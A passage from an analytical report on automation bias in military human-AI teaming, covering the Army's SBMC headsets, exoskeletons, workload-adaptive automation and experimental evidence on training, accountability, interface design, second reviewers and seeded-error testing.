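The successor programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), may combine the two problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) lists contracts worth $159 million for the defence company Anduril and $195 million for the start-up Rivet. Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort, Will Test Prototypes* reports that the Army has since added a third supplier.

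Rivet's chief executive says in Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026) that the company has delivered its first 70 smart-glasses prototypes. Anduril has built hundreds of headsets and tested some with the 75th Ranger Regiment. It plans to supply hundreds more, with an almost 70 per cent wider horizontal field of view, for tests that begin in early 2027. The Army may choose between the suppliers in 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2, Eyes Potential Army Downselect*.

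Anduril wants its software to recognise threats such as enemy trucks and artillery automatically, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Language models would turn a soldier's spoken requests into commands for machines. Former soldiers and analysts at the research organisation RAND doubt that anyone could follow the radio, the graphics and the surroundings at once. In the longer term, Rivet wants soldiers to direct AI agents that control drones and robots.

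Automatic recognition would turn the headset into a decision aid that can mark the wrong object. The Congressional Research Service warns that someone who gained control of SBMC could make it misidentify people and vehicles, which could lead soldiers to kill civilians or soldiers on their own side. Soldiers who had found the markers reliable would be poorly prepared for such errors.

Published accounts up to mid-October 2026 describe no SBMC test that measured how soldiers respond to wrong cues. The GAO expects Anduril to carry out continuous assessments and collect feedback from Army brigades. That feedback should reveal discomfort and poor images, problems the Army failed to fix in IVAS, but soldiers cannot report wrong markers they never noticed. Testers would have to insert some wrong markers and leave some real threats unmarked, then count soldiers' responses to each. They would also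 need to test the same cues on a handheld screen to find out whether the headset itself makes errors harder to catch.

### Exoskeletons and divided attention

An exoskeleton can affect how much attention a soldier has left for an aid that gives advice. Walking usually takes little thought, but if a powered frame moves slightly too early or too late, the wearer may have to think about each step.

In *Physical and Cognitive Load Effects Due to a Powered Lower-Body Exoskeleton*, Bequette, Norton and colleagues (2020) tested twelve military members on a simulated patrol, in which they followed a leader over obstacles while responding to visual and audio signals. Each person did this with the exoskeleton powered, with it switched off, and without it. Some responded more slowly to the visual signals when they wore the powered exoskeleton. The effects varied so much from person to person that the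 group's average is a poor guide to how a particular soldier will cope.

Mental work can also reduce an exoskeleton's physical benefit. In *Neural and biomechanical tradeoffs associated with human-exoskeleton interactions* (Zhu, Weston and colleagues, 2021), twelve people lifted a weight repeatedly with and without a back-support exoskeleton. The exoskeleton reduced the load on the lower back, but not when people did mental arithmetic as they lifted. A soldier who reads a headset while carrying ammunition could lose some of the exoskeleton's help.

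Neither experiment included a decision aid, so the link to automation bias is inferred from the attention model. Coping with an exoskeleton could leave less attention for checking an aid. In the earlier example, the aid is right 95 per cent of the time and the soldier overrides 2 per cent of its correct advice. If an exoskeleton reduced the share of the aid's errors that the soldier caught from 50 to 40 per cent, overall accuracy would fall only from 95.6 to 95.1 per cent, but the soldier would accept a fifth more wrong recommendations. A trial that recorded only overall accuracy would probably miss the change.

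However, an exoskeleton that carries part of a heavy load might leave a soldier less exhausted and more attentive after hours of marching. Wearers may also stop thinking about the frame once they are used to it. To find out, researchers would have to test experienced wearers at both the start and the end of a long march.

### Automation that responds to the body

Some devices are meant to measure an operator's workload and adjust the automation to suit. Sensors record signals such as brain waves, heartbeat and eye movements. Software trained on earlier recordings estimates whether the operator is overloaded, and the machine gives more help when the estimate passes a threshold.

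Wilson and Russell (2007) tested such a system with drone operators in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*. A neural network learned to distinguish each operator's signals under high and low mental workload. When it detected high workload during the mission, the system slowed the drones, giving the operator more time for the task.

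Operators performed better with this help than without it, and they gained more when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered it for each person instead of using the group average. The help also worked better than the same kind of help given at random times. Slowing a drone makes the job easier whenever it happens, so this comparison was needed to show that the signals contained useful information about when to help.

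The study does not show that brain and heart signals are the best way to tell when an operator needs help. The network learned from easy and difficult versions of the task, so it may partly have detected what people do when a task is difficult, such as moving their eyes more. A much simpler system could count the drones and targets that need attention and offer help when there are too many. Random timing is a weaker comparison than a trigger based on that count.

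Slowing the drones also avoided the risk of giving operators wrong advice. If the machine took over target identification whenever operators were overloaded, it would give them unchecked labels when they had the least attention to spare. Wilson and Russell's result is encouraging for systems that give operators more time, but it is not evidence about systems that make decisions for them.

False detections would be another problem outside the laboratory. Suppose an operator is overloaded for one hour of a ten-hour shift. A classifier that detects 85 per cent of overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others would flag 51 minutes correctly and 81 wrongly. Automation triggered by the classifier would therefore be on for longer when the operator did not need it than when they did. Each unexpected change could also make the operator lose track of what the machine was doing, as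 the crews of the 737 MAX aircraft and the USS John S. McCain did.

The same technology can also be used to reduce automation. In the 1990s NASA researchers built a system that compared faster and slower brain waves to estimate how engaged a person was in a flight task. When engagement fell, the system could return a task to manual control. This addresses the boredom Bainbridge described in people who monitor automation, whereas Wilson and Russell's system addresses overload. A military system would have to tell the two apart, because giving more work to someone already exhausted could make things worse, as the Berlin experiment on sleep loss suggests.

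Other body sensors give commanders information about the soldiers themselves. US Army researchers developed a way to estimate core body temperature from successive heart-rate readings, so that a unit could watch for heat illness without making soldiers swallow thermometer pills. Buller, Tharion and colleagues (2013), in *Estimation of human core temperature from sequential heart rate observations*, found that 95 per cent of the estimates were within 0.63 °C of the measured temperature. That is accurate enough to be useful, but a soldier with an estimated temperature of 39.0 °C could really be at 39.6 °C. A commander who sees no alarm and ignores a stumbling, confused soldier makes an omission error.

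### Several enhancements at once

Armies are likely to combine these devices, and they could interfere with one another. A stimulant that raises the heart rate might make a temperature estimate too high and cause errors in a workload classifier trained on people who had not taken the drug. An exoskeleton could cause similar errors because it changes how hard the body works at a given walking speed. A headset that displayed these readings would then give the soldier wrong advice about their condition, possibly while the drug made them feel more capable than they were.

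None of the experiments described here tested soldiers who used several enhancements at once while judging an AI's advice. Testing every combination of a headset, an exoskeleton, a stimulant and a workload sensor, each either present or absent, would require 16 groups, or 320 participants at 20 per group. A more practical start would be to test the pair that armies are most likely to use together, such as a headset and a stimulant, and to insert wrong markers in all four conditions (neither, each alone and both).

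Implants are even further from a useful test. Trials with paralysed patients have mainly measured whether a person can use brain signals to move a cursor, produce speech or control a robotic arm. Success at those tasks is weak evidence about whether a healthy soldier could recognise and reject wrong advice delivered through an implant.

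## Tests of training, interface and team design against over-reliance

A useful remedy for over-reliance makes operators catch more of an aid's wrong advice without making them reject much more of its right advice. Researchers have tried changing operators' training, their accountability, when they see the advice, what the display shows, and how people and machines divide the work. Most participants were students or online workers, so the results are more useful for choosing which remedies to test with soldiers than for predicting how well those remedies would work.

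### Practising with an aid that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people rely less on an aid after seeing it fail during practice. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during practice, when it missed two of ten faults.

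The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly, then missed one, later missed another, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second | 18% | 22% |

The percentages imply only about ten students per group, but the first difference is probably too large to be due to chance. After one real failure, the warned students did almost as well as the others. This fits the prediction that operators miss a system's first failure after a long run of correct performance more often than later ones. Operators who practice with failures can make that first miss in training.

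The benefit did not extend to wrong advice. About 74 per cent of the students followed the false diagnosis, and the rate was almost the same in each group. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which false diagnoses during practice made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them check more when the aid reported nothing. An air-defence crew that has practised only with false "hostile" labels may therefore be poorly prepared for an attacker that the aid does not label.

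About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. More checking would not have helped them unless they also learned to interpret the readings. The test came straight after the practice, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

### Telling people about automation bias

Explaining over-reliance takes less time than practising with a faulty aid. In Skitka's second experiment for NASA, 144 students each received one of three sets of instructions.

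| Instructions | Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's prompts against the instruments | 3.84 |
| You must check them | 3.31 |
| People tend to over-rely on aids; here are the two errors this causes, and you must check | 2.59 |

Learning about automation bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but had no effect on omission errors. The evidence is weaker than the report suggests, because its F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training doesn't match its other figures. If the groups were equal in size, the published averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 3.8. The improvement over the ordinary instructions would still be statistically significant, but the improvement over the instruction "you must check" could be due to chance.

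Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every prompt for half the students, which made no difference. The word appeared with both correct and incorrect prompts, so students could not use it to tell which ones needed checking.

Even the best-instructed students followed 43 per cent of the wrong prompts. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though this does not rule out a partial reduction. These results make it plausible, but do not show, that West Point's teaching about AI helped its cadets.

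The content of a warning may also matter. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI's help, people told about the system's errors checked its output more, but people told that they were responsible for the decision did not.

### Making people answer for their decisions

*Check the box!* distinguishes responsibility, the duty to do a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone. People who share a task with other people or with a machine can feel less responsible for it. Expecting an interview afterwards might counteract this.

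The evidence that accountability reduces over-reliance is mixed. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect.

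The test closest to a military task is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. This result is encouraging, but accountability may simply have made the students more sceptical, which is useful when an aid is wrong 40 per cent of the time but could lower accuracy when it is wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

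Accountability also has drawbacks. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent, but decided more slowly and had worse individual scores. In Wilkins's thesis, which seems to describe the same experiment, the combined score of person and agent did not change significantly.

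Wilkins found few studies of accountability in people using automation, and notes that an experimenter was usually present as an authority figure. How long the effect lasts is unknown. He also cites a review which found that accountability generally helps most when people learn of it before deciding and do not know their audience. But soldiers usually know their commander. If they think the commander wants more strikes, having to explain themselves could make them less willing to reject a target.

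*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that the interface design of a military decision aid can also weaken its users' sense of accountability. Accountability can improve decisions only if operators have the time and evidence to check the aid's output. Otherwise it mainly determines who takes the blame, as in Elish's account of moral crumple zones.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

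An interface can make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*. One asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

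The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals. Some participants worked without the AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate suggestion with explanation | Forced thinking |
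|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to think recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting.

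Forced thinking made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the forced-thinking group were correct about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion immediately. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, forced thinking would lower overall accuracy from about 69 to 65 per cent with an AI that was wrong on only one meal in 20. Forced thinking therefore makes most sense where the aid is often wrong or where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

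Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. But when they compared the types of design directly, the only significant difference was in perceived complexity (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The evidence on liking and trust is correlational. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

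They also conclude that forced thinking helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove (21 and 17 percentage points). The difference was clearer for the full answer, which included the replacement, but very few people in either group got the full answer right.

An army can order operators to use a display they dislike, but an operator in a hurry can enter an arbitrary first answer just to see the advice. Time is a more serious obstacle. A 30-second delay would use up half of the minute a Patriot crew has. On a list of 1,000 targets, it would add more than eight hours of one reviewer's time, which is little time to spend to avoid a wrong strike but hard to spare when planners have only days.

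### Reliability, reasons and explanations

Information about an aid can help operators decide when to check its suggestions. Wang and colleagues found that people relied on a combat identification aid more appropriately once they knew its true reliability. The evidence for showing the aid's confidence in each suggestion is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain, and these participants did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

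*Agent transparency* means showing what a software agent is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants direct a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency, and comparing each person's results across the levels keeps differences in ability from hiding an effect.

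*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) summarises two studies of such interfaces. Transparency could improve performance and help people calibrate their trust, without necessarily increasing their workload. It also increased trust, but adding information about the agent's uncertainty did not increase trust further, which is not a problem if more trust was unwarranted.

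*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reported a less favourable result from a newer experiment, in which an aid recommended manoeuvring left or right. When the aid recommended the worse manoeuvre, people using the transparent version followed it 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for people using the version without transparency. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 8 percentage points lower to 26 higher, so the experiment cannot rule out a substantial increase in over-reliance. Participants rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, so they did not follow it blindly.

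Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed the research in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations of individual recommendations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom evaluate each explanation and may instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. If so, a fluent explanation of a wrong answer could be worse than no explanation.

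Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that encourage people to verify the advice. For example, "hostile, 94 per cent confident" gives an air-defence operator nothing to check, whereas "hostile because it is descending and has not answered on the transponder" gives the operator two facts to check. If the altitude display shows the aircraft climbing, the operator can tell that the system has made an error. The check would not help if the altitude data were wrong in both the explanation and the display.

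A test of explanations has to include recommendations known to be wrong, and the Israeli experiments on strike approvals did not. Palantir's new tools for flagging inconsistent intelligence in Maven need a similar test that includes some targets whose records are consistent but out of date.

### Who decides when the automation is on

Designers can fix the division of work in advance, let the machine adjust it (*adaptive automation*), or let the operator choose (*adaptable automation*). The fixed arrangement is the most predictable. Adaptive automation can help at the right moment, as it did for the drone operators in Wilson and Russell's study, but unexpected changes can confuse people about what the machine is doing.

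Adaptable automation avoids that surprise but relies on operators to choose well. According to *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), operators prefer to choose when to use automated support but seldom use it appropriately, and they tend to make decisions on too little evidence. In the study, participants judged the movement patterns of ships with the help of a machine-learning aid. At first they had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid heavily. Later they could choose how much evidence to gather and how much to use the aid.

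When trained participants were free to choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still did better than on trials without the aid. The training may have given them better habits, or the aid may have been good enough to help anyone who used it. Comparing aided with unaided trials cannot separate these explanations, which would require another group who could choose freely from the start.

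Better performance with a good aid does not show that people will catch its errors. The US Army aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study used automation more by choice than in response to prompts, so giving operators control could increase reliance on a bad aid as well as a good one.

To compare the three arrangements fairly, researchers could pair participants. One would choose when to switch the automation on and off, and the other would receive it at the same moments without choosing. A third group could get the same total amount of automation on a fixed schedule. If all three groups received the same wrong advice, differences in commission errors would show whether choice and timing matter when the amount of automation is equal.

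### Why a second reviewer may not double the protection

Half of the crews in Skitka's second experiment were pairs, in which the co-pilot had to help monitor the gauges and map while doing multiplication problems. Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than people working alone. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events for which they got no prompt, or 31 per cent. If each member of a pair had missed 31 per cent independently, both would have missed only about 10 per cent, or 0.6 events out of six.

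With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large but could have missed a small one. The arithmetic problems may have taken up much of the co-pilot's attention, but second reviewers in a command post usually have other work too.

People may also make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka cites an experiment in which people detecting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Suppose one reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong targets. Two reviewers working independently at that rate would together miss 9 per cent. If each made less effort and caught only 50 per cent, they would miss 25 per cent, only slightly fewer than the 30 per cent one careful reviewer would miss.

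Two reviewers can lower accuracy even when they are independent and equally careful, because each will reject some correct advice. In the following example, the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and each reviewer catches half of its errors and overrides 2 per cent of its correct recommendations.

| Rule | Wrong advice caught | Right advice overridden | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 2% | 95.6% |
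| Two reviewers, either can reject | 75% | 4% | 95.0% |
| Two reviewers, both must reject | 25% | 0.04% | 96.2% |

Letting either reviewer reject the aid's advice catches the most of the aid's errors, but leaves the team no more accurate than the aid alone. Requiring both to reject it gives the best accuracy but catches the fewest of those errors. In a strike on a building, a wrong approval may kill civilians while a wrong rejection may only cause a delay, so letting either reviewer reject is usually better despite its lower accuracy. The balance could be different for defense against an incoming missile.

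A second reviewer, like a second sensor, needs different evidence to be most useful, and should not know what the first one decided.

### Official advice and the evidence for it

Some official rules go beyond the evidence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines a European Union law that requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable users to be aware of automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that awareness may reduce commission errors, but they give no reason to expect fewer omissions. The law exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, although armies could adopt the same rule.

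RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), written for US Army Futures Command, examines the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI and recommends ways to overcome them. According to the report, members of the best small units know one another extremely well, and the best staffs absorb their commander's style over time. The report predicts that civilian experience will be useful but will need a lot of adaptation.

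Experiments suggest that familiarity with a reliable aid can make people check it less, which is a risk of treating a human-machine team like a close-knit unit. Soldiers therefore need to become familiar with the aid's failures as well as its successes.

The US National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming, written for the Air Force, is largely a research agenda on topics including transparency, trust, bias and training. This focus on further research seems justified, since most remedies for over-reliance have support from only one or two small experiments with civilians.

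Kahn and colleagues argue that understanding automation bias requires studying users, technical design and organisations together. Researchers have tested the first two far more than the third. They can randomly assign students to different displays, but armies rarely assign whole units at random to different rules of engagement or staffing levels, though they could do so in exercises.

### How many errors to plant in a test

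An army can test its own crews with seeded errors without waiting for better experiments, but a small test can be misleadingly reassuring.

If an operator misses errors at a true rate of *m*, and each error is an independent test, the chance of catching all of 30 seeded errors is (1 − *m*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *m* is 9.5 per cent, so a perfect score on 30 errors is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 10 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

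| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15 per cent. If ten operators each catch all 30 errors, pooling their results gives a limit of about 1 per cent for their average miss rate, but one of them could still be much worse than the rest.

The result also applies only to the kind of error tested. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study handled missed alarms and false diagnoses so differently that a good score on one would have been little help in predicting the other. A commander who wants a limit of 1 per cent for each of four errors (false "hostile" labels, false "friendly" labels, missing alerts and faulty shared data) needs about 300 examples of each, or 1,200 in all. To test responses to faulty shared data, the trainer has to alter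 the record behind the label and leave the correct information in a source that the operator could reasonably consult.

The trainer should also count how often operators reject right advice, because someone who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. This is easier to measure, since most of the aid's advice is right. In the earlier example, the break-even override rate was about 2.6 per cent, so about 115 right recommendations with no overrides would be enough to show that the operator is below it.

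Operators who know about the test will probably check more than usual. Even if they don't know, the seeded errors can make them more alert. If an aid normally errs once in 1,000 labels and a trainer adds 30 false labels to each 1,000, operators encounter errors about 31 times as often as in normal work. Spreading 300 seeded errors more thinly, at one per 100 labels, would require 30,000 labels.

Another approach is to keep planting errors indefinitely as part of the job. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell the screener which ones were fake. This measures the catch rate under people's actual working conditions and gives them continuing practice.

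In air defence, a trainer would have to do this in simulators or with weapons locked, because a false "hostile" label on a live console could get someone killed. Crews who often see planted threats might also assume that a real one is another test.
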